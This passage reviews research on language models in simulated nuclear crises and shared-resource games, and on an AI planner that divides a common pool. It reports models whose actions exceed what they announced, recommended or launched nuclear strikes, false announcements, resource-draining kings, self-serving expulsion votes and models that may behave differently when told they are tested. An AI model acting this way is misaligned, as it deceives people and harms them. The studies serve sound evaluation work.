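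The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but how aggressive they were depended on the model and how the researchers used it. Models made different choices when asked to write out a discussion among the players than when asked only to state what the team would do. The discussions contained little real exchange between the players. The models also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences, and even describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

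A tendency to write agreeable discussions is a weakness in an adviser on war, because disagreement can change a decision. In the first days of the Cuban crisis, most of President Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike. After several days of argument, many of them favoured a naval blockade instead, which gave both governments time to negotiate.

### Payne's nuclear crises

The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another or against themselves. Each game involved two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

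Each turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the crisis, how far it could believe its opponent, and its own ability to judge.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions at once. The side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory, and a bigger gap between the actions meant a bigger gain.
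5. If an action was at the nuclear level, there was a 5–15% chance that an "accident" would raise it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

A side won outright if it gained a large enough lead in territory. Otherwise, the side that was ahead when time ran out won. Twelve of the games had a story deadline of 12 to 20 turns, such as the date when mining permits expired. The other nine could run for 40 turns.

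The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military measures. The other ten involved nuclear weapons, from announcing that their use was under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and population with them. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the scores that ranked them.

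The table shows how many of the 21 games reached each nuclear threshold, and how often each model crossed it in the games it played.

| Threshold | All games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | three instances | 0% | 7% | 14% |

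A tactical strike hits a military target such as an army in the field, while a strategic attack targets the enemy's homeland and cities. The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high because they count every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on the ladder, including two that are threats to destroy cities rather than strikes. Payne reports three cases in which a model made a strategic threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, but nuclear strikes were still very common.

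Full nuclear war was much rarer, and only one of the three instances was deliberate. Gemini chose it in a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy attack. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe but still extreme action, and the accident rule escalated it to full nuclear war. One of those actions was a final warning before a strategic attack, and the other was a series of tactical strikes. A leader who chooses such actions accepts some risk of escalating further by accident.

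No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Models sometimes reduced the violence, for example by following a nuclear threat with a conventional attack. Nuclear threats seldom made opponents back down. After an action at the nuclear level, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

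GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one. Without a deadline, it usually showed restraint. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in only one of six games and lost all six. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold in all eight games and won six. Testers who had seen only the games without a deadline might have called it too timid. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, such as a plot to overthrow the government, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

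Claude's announcements became less reliable as the stakes rose. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once it turned to nuclear action, it usually did more than it had announced. Deception can be sensible in a game, but in a real crisis, a government that says a strike will be its last needs its enemy to believe it.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

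Twenty-one games are too few to measure small differences. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test that they could repeat many times. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The rest were about whether to join arms-control agreements, build nuclear weapons, or stop another country from building them.

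The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by making different real countries the decision-maker and, in some versions, adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Choosing at random would have given 40%. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

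The models' answers were less consistent than a government would want from an adviser. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with agreement ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that a second try might have produced non-nuclear advice. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

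The models' advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic strike had a smaller effect, raising the rate significantly for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

A model's advice on one nuclear question also poorly predicted its advice on others. GLM and Gemini recommended against cooperating with arms-control agreements about 70% of the time, but Gemini was the model most likely to recommend no escalation in a crisis. All eight models almost always advised countries against building nuclear weapons.

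The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show that 23% is too many nuclear recommendations or that 8% is few enough. North Korea's conventional army is weak compared with its enemies' armies, so a strategist might think it would need to threaten nuclear use earlier. The difference between 31% and 10% could therefore reflect prejudice, sound analysis of how countries differ, or both.

The benchmark also doesn't compare the models with humans. Every model would look restrained if a panel of experienced diplomats recommended nuclear threats in 30% of the same scenarios, but dangerous if the panel did so in 2%. The agreement figure is hard to interpret for the same reason, because nobody knows how often five diplomats would agree, or how often one would give the same answer a month later. Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer the scenarios, but note that experts disagree sharply,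 so the panel would have to be large.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors (2026)* compared six models with students who had played four political simulations at American universities. The models and students had the same reading material and options. Officials who have worked through a real crisis would be a better comparison, but they are much harder to recruit.

### Experiments in which models held back

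Six months before he published his nuclear games, Payne reported an experiment in which models almost never chose the most aggressive option. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, was testing prospect theory, the finding by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people take more risks when they expect to lose something than when they expect to gain. He gave five models disputes over borders, seas and trade routes, and each dispute came with three choices:

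- **Negotiate:** a certain gain of half a point.
- **Match** the other side's move: a 50% chance of one point.
- **Escalate:** a 25% chance of two points.

Each choice is worth half a point on average, so the choices differ only in risk. In other versions of the same disputes, the points were losses the model could prevent.

The models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions in English, but they took moderate risks more often when they faced a loss. In the border dispute, for example, they matched the other side's move 75% of the time when they stood to lose and 32% when they stood to gain. In a sports scenario with the same odds, models that were behind chose the riskiest play 86% of the time. Payne suggests that the language of diplomacy led the models to act as responsible statesmen.

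He concluded that the earlier warnings about escalation were too simple. That criticism is fair, but his experiment made restraint easy. Negotiating guaranteed a gain, escalating offered no higher average reward, and there was no opponent to strike back or take advantage. In his later games, which rewarded the side that escalated further, models escalated readily.

Elbaum and Panter asked whether users could reduce escalation without retraining a model. They reran a version of Rivera and colleagues' simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. First, they lowered its "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are. That cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Next, they told the model to write private thoughts on how to de-escalate before it acted, and this cut the score by 57%. Nuclear actions fell from about six in ten simulations to none.

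These small changes had large effects, and Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model, and ten simulations can't show that nuclear use has become rare. If the model used nuclear weapons in one simulation out of ten on average, there would be a 35% chance of seeing no nuclear use in ten simulations. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so they can't say whether the calmer advice was better. If a sentence or two can make a model more peaceful, a user who wants a war could probably make it more aggressive just as easily.

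*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of the prompt could also matter. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in a board game against Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game at once with no possibility of retaliation. The first nine rounds were fixed, and each model chose Alpha's move in the last. The prompt stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win, but it did not mention civilians or ethics.

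Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched much less often in Japanese than in English, except when Alpha would lose without a launch. When Alpha was far ahead and had no need to launch, the model launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, the rates were 93% and 17%. When Alpha would lose without a launch, they were 97% and 90%. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was far ahead. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

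To find out why, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt and Alpha far ahead, the model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning was more likely to mention moral duty or civilian deaths. Even among the English runs in the main experiment, the model launched in one of the 13 in which it used such words and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not.

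The words may not have caused the restraint, since the model wrote its reasons and its decision together. Another Claude model produced the translations and may have changed their tone. But poor translation can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because the prompt was in English both times. If the language a model reasons in can change whether it recommends killing millions of people who pose no nuclear threat, the model has no firm rule against doing so.

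### Why do the results differ so much?

Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues each gave GPT-5.2 the option of using nuclear weapons, so comparing their results can show how much the model's choices depend on the test.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold |
|---|---|
| Payne's games without a deadline | One game in six |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Eight games in eight |
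| Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent's game, in English | 100% of runs |

Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games in which a model crossed the threshold at least once, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would contain one. Similarly, a model that recommends a nuclear strike once in fifty answers may seem safe in a single test, but a government might consult it dozens of times in one crisis, which would make at least one such recommendation much more likely.

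The rules of the games are probably the biggest factor in what the models chose. Touchent's prompt demanded a win and set no penalty for a launch. Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further. In his scenarios, he told the models that backing down would make allies defect, or that failing to strike first would mean "certain destruction". In both studies, winning depended on territory or resources, and deaths did not affect the score. The designers chose that goal, just as the designers of the simulated fishing agents chose to have them learn from profit alone.

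The rules also help explain why no model made concessions. In Payne's games, one side's gain was always the other's loss, so a concession would have brought a model closer to losing. The models had no deal available like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis. In that deal, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, while the United States promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Both leaders could present that as better than war.

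Against critics who think the set-up produced the results, Payne makes the good point that the same rules and stories led to very different behaviour in different models. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one of them was slowly losing. So the rules didn't force the models to use nuclear weapons. The rules could still have pushed every model in the same direction, but we can't tell how far without human players in the same games.

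Experiments that avoid refusals may also make models look more aggressive than they are. Touchent presented the launch as a move in an academic game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, would not answer when asked directly whether to launch. Payne left one Gemini model out of his 2025 experiment because it often declined to decide in the military scenarios. Both designs avoided refusals, which may be the most restrained answers a model can give. A model might also treat a real crisis more seriously than a game, and some evidence suggests that models judge war differently when researchers tell them it is a test.

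The text models are trained on probably also influences their choices. Payne points out that it includes a large Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, with its special vocabulary for the survivors of the bombings, carries different associations. The influence is complicated, though. In Payne's 2025 experiment, models escalated slightly more often in French than in English, while in Touchent's, Claude Sonnet was less likely to launch in French when Alpha was ahead.

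How developers later train a model also matters. Payne thinks that human feedback taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but only up to a point, and that the deadlines pushed it past that point. He can't confirm this, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training.

Fixed menus of options only partly explain the models' choices. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their prompts with "None of the above" added. In the escalation scenarios, models chose it only 19% of the time. Across all four subjects, the models proposed 40 alternatives, and only one involved nuclear weapons. The menu mattered more for arms control, where models often proposed cooperating on conditions that the original options did not allow. In Payne's games, models had eight ways to concede and used none of them, so a lack of peaceful options can't explain their failure to concede.

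These experiments are better evidence about how reliable AI models are than about whether they are more warlike than people. The same model can seem pacifist or extremely aggressive depending on the deadline, the scoring and the wording. This inconsistency is a strong reason not to let current models decide whether to use force. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, which might be much more consistent, though consistency would help only if its aims were good.

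People are inconsistent too, as the two groups of Obama officials were. But a president facing a real nuclear war could lose their children and their city, and has usually read about Hiroshima with some horror. Payne suggests that this kind of fear may have helped keep leaders from using nuclear weapons. So fear may be useful to someone deciding whether to start a nuclear war, even though Arkin counts its absence as an advantage for a robot at a checkpoint.

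### What have governments promised?

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

In 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement, affirming the need for human control over the decision itself. Both are political statements rather than treaties with inspections.

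The word "informing" matters because a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Suppose an AI system classifies the warning as real, estimates how many people will die, and ranks a nuclear strike first among three responses. If the president approves the strike, a human has made the decision, as the narrower promise requires, but she has relied on the system for nearly everything she knows about the attack. Petrov could check his satellites against ground radar and his own idea of what an attack would look like. A president would need a similar way to check the AI, and enough time to use it.

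## Do AI agents hold back when they share a resource?

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a shared resource that AI companies have already overloaded. Small code-hosting websites went down because the companies' competing crawlers, programs that download pages automatically to gather training text for language models, made too many requests. When a site went down, none of the crawlers could use it. Researchers have used invented fisheries, orchards and power supplies to test whether language models hold back when they can see the stock and choose how much to take.

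### The GovSim fishery

The best-known of these experiments is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues describe in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five copies of a language model play fishers who share a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Every agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The agents learn what each of them caught and discuss it.
3. The fish left in the lake double, up to the limit of 100 tonnes.

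If fewer than five tonnes remain, the fishery collapses. The resource survives if it lasts for 12 months.

A full lake can supply 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 tonnes per agent. If each agent takes just two tonnes more, the lake starts the second month with 80 tonnes and the third with 40, which is less than the 60 tonnes the agents would take.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this fishery and in two similar games, about a pasture and about pollution. The resource survived most often with GPT-4o, in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47%. With most of the other models, it never lasted the full year. Groups overused the resource more when the agents could not talk to each other.

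In another version, the researchers added a prompt based on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The resource then lasted about four months longer on average. But the prompt also told each agent how much each person could catch without depleting the stock, so the agent didn't have to calculate it. The improvement suggests that many agents would hold back if they knew the limit, but it doesn't show whether the moral question or the number made the difference.

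A shared resource can collapse because agents fail to foresee what their catches will do to the stock, fail to coordinate, or don't care what the others lose. Piatti and colleagues' results mainly support the first explanation, since models that were better at predicting the effects of a catch also sustained the resource for longer.

### Newer models at the lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) ran the fishery with eight newer models, five times each. It added a rule that any agent whose catch and savings totaled less than seven tonnes in a month starved and left the game for good.

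| Model | Runs in which the fish lasted | Runs in which they lasted and nobody starved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The fish lasted in 72.5% of all runs, so the average newer model did better than the best model of 2024. This is only a rough comparison because of the extra rule and the missing pasture and pollution games, but the improvement is probably real.

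Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied the lake in less than three months on average. Mistral Large 3's agents held back too much. They never took more than the sustainable yield, so the lake was full every month, but some of them caught too little to live on. On average, fewer than two of the five were left at the end. Mistral Large 3 would still have received a perfect score if the only measure were the number of fish in the lake.

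### People and models picking apples

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of humans with groups of GPT-4 agents playing the same harvesting game. Players move around a field with six apple trees and try to collect as many apples as they can. How fast a tree regrows its apples depends on how many it still has, and if someone picks the last one, the tree disappears. Every group also included a program that picked apples constantly, whatever the state of the trees. The researchers occasionally removed some apples at random. Each group played nine scenarios of increasing difficulty, and some groups could communicate.

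The human groups left more apples and trees than the model groups, with or without communication. People and models picked at similar rates, so the researchers think the human groups did better because people tended to leave the last apple on a tree while the models took it. The model groups regularly ran out of apples before the 250-step game ended. The researchers then had people play a 1,000-step game in which apples grew back more slowly. The human groups kept the resource alive, though with only about a quarter of the apples and 60% of the trees. The researchers didn't test models on the longer game because the model groups had not lasted through the short one.

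Several things besides willingness to hold back could explain the gap. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and newer models might do better. People saw the field on a screen, while software gave each model a written description of its view, so a model may not have realised it was taking a last apple. The greedy program also made the game partly a test of how players deal with a cheat. Players could attack one another, and the researchers suspect that people worked together to keep the program away from some of the apples, which is a useful skill in a commons but different from taking less oneself.

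The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the models failed to think ahead, since they may have had less information than the people did. Giving people the written description instead of the picture would show how much this difference mattered.

### Failing to look ahead

A game about electricity gives better evidence on foresight. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model act as electricity users who share a reserve. Each user has a battery and some power of its own, but together they need another 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and refills by the same logistic formula as the 1,000-tonne fishery, so it refills fastest when half full. Users can also cut their demand, add power to the reserve, or fall back on the public grid.

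The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the game lasted. It warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but did not ask the agents to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken, and they did not know the game would end after 24 rounds.

The main experiment varied only how fast the reserve refilled. When it could refill by at least 11 kWh a night, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept it healthy. When it could refill by no more than 9.17 kWh, all three drained it, almost completely in 29 of 30 runs. At the start, the agents could have closed the gap between demand and refill if each had saved about 0.5 kWh from a nightly demand of 10 kWh. GPT-5.4 mini's agents asked for only 4% more than the maximum refill during the first 12 rounds, but the shortage grew over time,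 as in the logistic fishery.

The agents were mainly harming themselves, because the same four needed the reserve later. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's, but at 90% they would drain it in much the same way as the models did. So selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The models acted as if they gave too little weight to the future, but the experiment can't show whether they did, or whether they planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to coordinate.

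*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) comes closer to separating them by giving one agent power over the others. Four copies of a model share a pool that starts at $120. The game lasts up to 12 rounds. In each round, the agents choose how much to take, and what remains doubles, up to $120. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves.

In the equal version, everyone chooses at the same time and can take up to $30. In the second version, a boss with the same limit chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a king also chooses last but can take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king first tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it.

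The table covers six of the eleven models Borah tested. It shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds in five runs of each version.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

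Even a completely selfish king has good reason to wait. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each every round, leaving $75. If the king takes it all immediately, it earns $25 and the game ends. If it takes nothing, it earns $18.75 and the pool refills. If it waits until the last round to take everything, it earns about $231 in total. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the kings similarly took little at first and a large share at the end. GPT-4o mini's kings took 96% of what was left, and the pool collapsed within a round or two.

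Poor coordination doesn't explain the king's failure well, since the king has already seen what the others took. Nor does ignorance of the rules. When Borah asked six models directly whether to take the maximum at once or harvest sustainably over several rounds, they chose the better plan 92–96% of the time. In another test, GPT-4o mini picked a sustainable amount every time. These models could work out the consequences when asked, but often did not act accordingly during the game.

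Borah set the randomness of the models' answers to zero, so the five runs of each version may have been very similar, and the percentages are less precise than they look. He based the game on an experiment with people. GPT-4o's kings behaved most like the human ones, and smaller models took three or four times as much. But the people played only one round, so they had less reason than the models to hold back.

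### Failing to agree

Most users of a shared resource have to decide how much to take before they see what everyone else takes, and this decision gets harder as the group grows. To study large groups, Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini to write strategies in advance as computer code. They requested a selfish strategy in half the prompts and one that served the group in the other half. Running the code took little enough computation to allow games with up to 256 players.

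In each of the resource game's 20 rounds, every player takes either a restrained share or twice as much. If everyone takes the double share from a full stock, nothing is left. In a group of four, one player taking the double share removes an extra 12.5% of the stock, enough for that player to notice the loss later. In a group of 64, it removes only an extra 0.8%, so a player who holds back gives up half of what it could have taken and can hardly see the benefit.

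Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who compared results and tended to copy whichever model and instruction had earned more. Populations that played in groups of four ended up 91% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. Those that played in groups of 64 ended up 15% of the way, and about four in five of their users had selfish strategies.

This supports the second explanation, failure to coordinate. It is little evidence of the models' own concern for others, because the researchers chose the instructions and assumed that users would copy successful strategies. The models still differed in how well they carried out instructions to serve the group. When all 64 players in a group had strategies meant to serve it, Claude's and GPT's strategies did well, but Gemini's reached only half of the possible welfare. The players also could not talk to or punish each other, unlike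 the villagers in Ostrom's cases, who wrote and enforced rules.

Rehm tested whether models could do the same. In his main experiment, agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, and vote on them after each harvest. A law could cap catches, fine offenders, redistribute savings or expel members. When there was enough fish for everyone, laws raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5% to 75%. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from failing every time to succeeding in four runs out of five. But the overall improvement was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

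Laws barely helped in the harshest version, in which the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. Unless the group had savings, someone had to leave or starve. Groups with laws avoided starvation in one run out of 40, and groups without them never did. Agents often drafted laws to expel members but then voted them down. Giving the group a reserve of 100 tonnes at the start raised the success rate to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in ten of the 11 successful runs. The group still had to pass a law to share out the reserve, so agents could agree on a law when it didn't require someone to leave or starve.

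In the apple game, communication helped the models more than it helped people, but both groups rarely proposed or agreed on a joint plan. Most messages only passed on information. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied false messages in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, using a game where twenty agents running GPT-5 mini built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours and used up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could help the biosphere grow back.

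When agents could announce their next attack, the share of games that everyone lost fell from 40% to 7%, and the biosphere left at the end rose from 26% to 42% of its starting level. But attacks became slightly more common, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%.

Some agents made false announcements even when the prompt did not give them permission to lie. They did so more often with permission, mainly by bluffing or diverting attention rather than by direct betrayal. The researchers counted an announcement as false if the agent then did something else, so some apparent lies may have been changes of plan.

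Games in which the prompt explicitly allowed lying ended with slightly more of the biosphere left. Showing agents how often their neighbours had kept their word helped more. It raised the amount left from 40% to 54% when the prompt didn't explicitly allow lying, which is some evidence that lack of trust was part of the problem. Agents also used less of the biosphere when the researchers told them how much remained, which suggests that poor information caused some of the damage. The experiment is a poor test of indifference because the false claim about regrowth could have led agents to believe they could repair the damage they caused.

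### Not caring what others lose

Indifference to others is difficult to measure, because an agent can also harm them by planning badly. The expulsion votes in Rehm's study are a better test, since they set one agent's survival against another's. In the fishery, Qwen 3.5 122B voted for expulsion proposals it had made 85% of the time when they turned out to remove another agent, and 3% of the time when they turned out to remove itself. Seven of the eight models favoured themselves in this way.

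Rehm also had the models vote many times on the same law, which expelled a named agent, while varying a short note in the prompt. When the lake could not feed everyone and the prompt had no note, agents accepted their own expulsion in 34% of votes. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%.

The agents were just as inconsistent in protecting one another. Across all levels of scarcity, telling voters that an expelled agent would die reduced support for expulsion by only 10 percentage points, while telling them that expulsion required evidence and a prior warning reduced it by 28 points. In a separate test with a different law, agents approved an expulsion in 8% of votes when the ballot named the victim and the removal was immediate, but in 55% when the removal would come later and the ballot did not name the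 victim. Most voters in the second case still mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so they had not overlooked it.

These results only partly support the view that the models are indifferent to others. The models often put themselves first, but a consistently indifferent agent would not offer to leave the group because of one sentence about duty. As in the simulated wars, much of what looked like character depended on the wording of the prompt. A company could easily make its agents more considerate by changing the prompt, and a competitor could make its own more selfish in the same way.

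### Has better reasoning made agents more cooperative?

In the experiments, better reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. It should help when restraint is in each agent's own long-term interest, as it was in the energy game. It could do harm when an agent gains by leaving the restraint to others, because a more capable agent is more likely to notice this.

In GovSim, the stronger models generally did better. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) found that models trained to reason at length were more likely to free-ride in a game about paying for a public good, and less willing to pay to punish free-riders. In Borah's equal game, the reasoning model o3 sustained the pool in every run, while o4-mini, another reasoning model, did so in only two of five.

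To test the effect of reasoning, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had the same models reason more under the worst shortage in their main experiment. Comparing different models can't isolate this effect, because they also differ in size and training. The researchers scored how far the reserve fell below its most productive level, from 0 if it never did to 1 if it was empty throughout. More reasoning reduced Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.10. GPT's score rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and Grok's hardly changed, but neither change was statistically significant.

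Rehm made a similar comparison in his harshest fishery. Extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, although Qwen 3.5 Flash did worse and lost its fishery in every run. The agents that reasoned longer proposed and passed more expulsions. All 11 runs without starvation involved removing members, which Rehm did not count as starvation. In the 15 runs where the fish lasted, about two agents remained on average, although a healthy lake could have fed four.

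## Can AI plan resource use better when people set the goal?

The language models that emptied lakes and energy reserves were users of a shared resource, and each had its own supply to protect. An AI system can also work as a planner, managing a resource for other people. They give it a measurable goal, such as the largest total catch over 40 years, and it decides who gets how much, which land to restore or how large the quota should be. A planner doesn't compete for a share or have to choose the goal, so its task depends mostly on knowledge and calculation, where a machine has its best chance of beating people.

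### A planner that practised on imitation people

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested a planner on groups of real people. Four players depend on a pool that starts full, at 200 units. Each round has three steps:

1. The planner divides the pool, or part of it, among the players.
2. Each player keeps some of what they receive as earnings and returns the rest.
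3. The returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can't hold more than 200.

If the planner hands out the whole pool, the players must return about 71% of it, or 143 units, to fill it again. They can then keep 57 units between them every round, or nearly 2,300 over a 40-round game. If they all keep everything in the first round, they earn only 200 units and the game ends. But in any single round, a player earns the most by keeping their whole share while the others refill the pool.

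The researchers compared the trained planner with three rules they had written. Each rule hands out the whole pool every round. The equal rule gives everyone the same amount, the proportional rule gives more to players who returned more in the last round, and the mixed rule is halfway between the two. Suppose three players return 36 units each and the fourth keeps all 50. The pool then holds 151. The equal rule gives all four players about 38, so it doesn't penalize the fourth player for keeping everything. The proportional rule gives the other three about 50 each and the fourth nothing. A player with nothing can't return anything, so under this rule a player who keeps everything in one round gets nothing for the rest of the game.

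A planner that learns by trial and error needs far more games than people would play. The researchers therefore recorded several hundred games between people and trained neural networks to imitate the players. The planner practised with these simulated players, with the group's total earnings as its reward. Then 160 new groups of four people played, 40 under each of the three rules and 40 under the planner.

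| | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Share of those with all four players still active | Inequality of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 5% | 100% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed rule | 30% | 100% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional rule | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | 55% | Just over 0.2 |

The last column gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person earns everything. It is low for the equal and mixed rules partly because most of those pools ran out and nobody earned much. The planner's groups earned about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, which had the highest earnings of the three rules. The pool survived about as often under the planner as under the proportional rule, but the proportional rule never kept all four players in the game.

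The planner divided the pool more equally when it was full and favoured reliable players when it was low. It shut out players who kept too much, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. The researchers had rewarded the planner only for total earnings, so this degree of equality probably arose because players who come back can help refill the pool.

Next, the researchers wrote a rule that copied this behaviour and was simple enough to explain in a few sentences. Like the mixed rule, it blends equal and proportional shares, but the equal part, *w*, depends on the size of the pool, *R*:

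*w = (R/200)²²*

When the pool is full, the rule gives every player the same amount. At 190 units it divides only 32% of the pool equally, and at 180 only 10%. In a second experiment, groups earned about as much under this rule as under the planner, and their earnings were more equal. Groups under a retrained planner later earned somewhat more than groups under the rule, but again less equally. The players clearly preferred the rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand.

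Their preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because players under the simple rule had read how it worked, while players under the planner had read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. A fuller explanation might have made the planner more popular, but a neural network's choices are hard to explain briefly and accurately. A fishing village would have good reason to choose the rule anyway, because any skipper could check the manager's arithmetic. The village could then benefit from what the AI had discovered without giving it any authority.

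Koster and colleagues compared the planner with fixed rules, not with skilled human managers, who might also have thought of shutting out a cheat for a few rounds. The players couldn't talk, vote or punish one another, although people who share a real resource often can. The planner also controlled every unit in the pool, whereas a fisheries manager has to stop people from taking fish without permission.

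The method also depends on virtual players that behave like real people. In this game, they predicted the results for real groups very closely. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this kind of research, that results from simulated economies are only as good as the model and its fit to the data. Researchers can record hundreds of online games in a few weeks, but they have no such record of how skippers behave as a fishery collapses.

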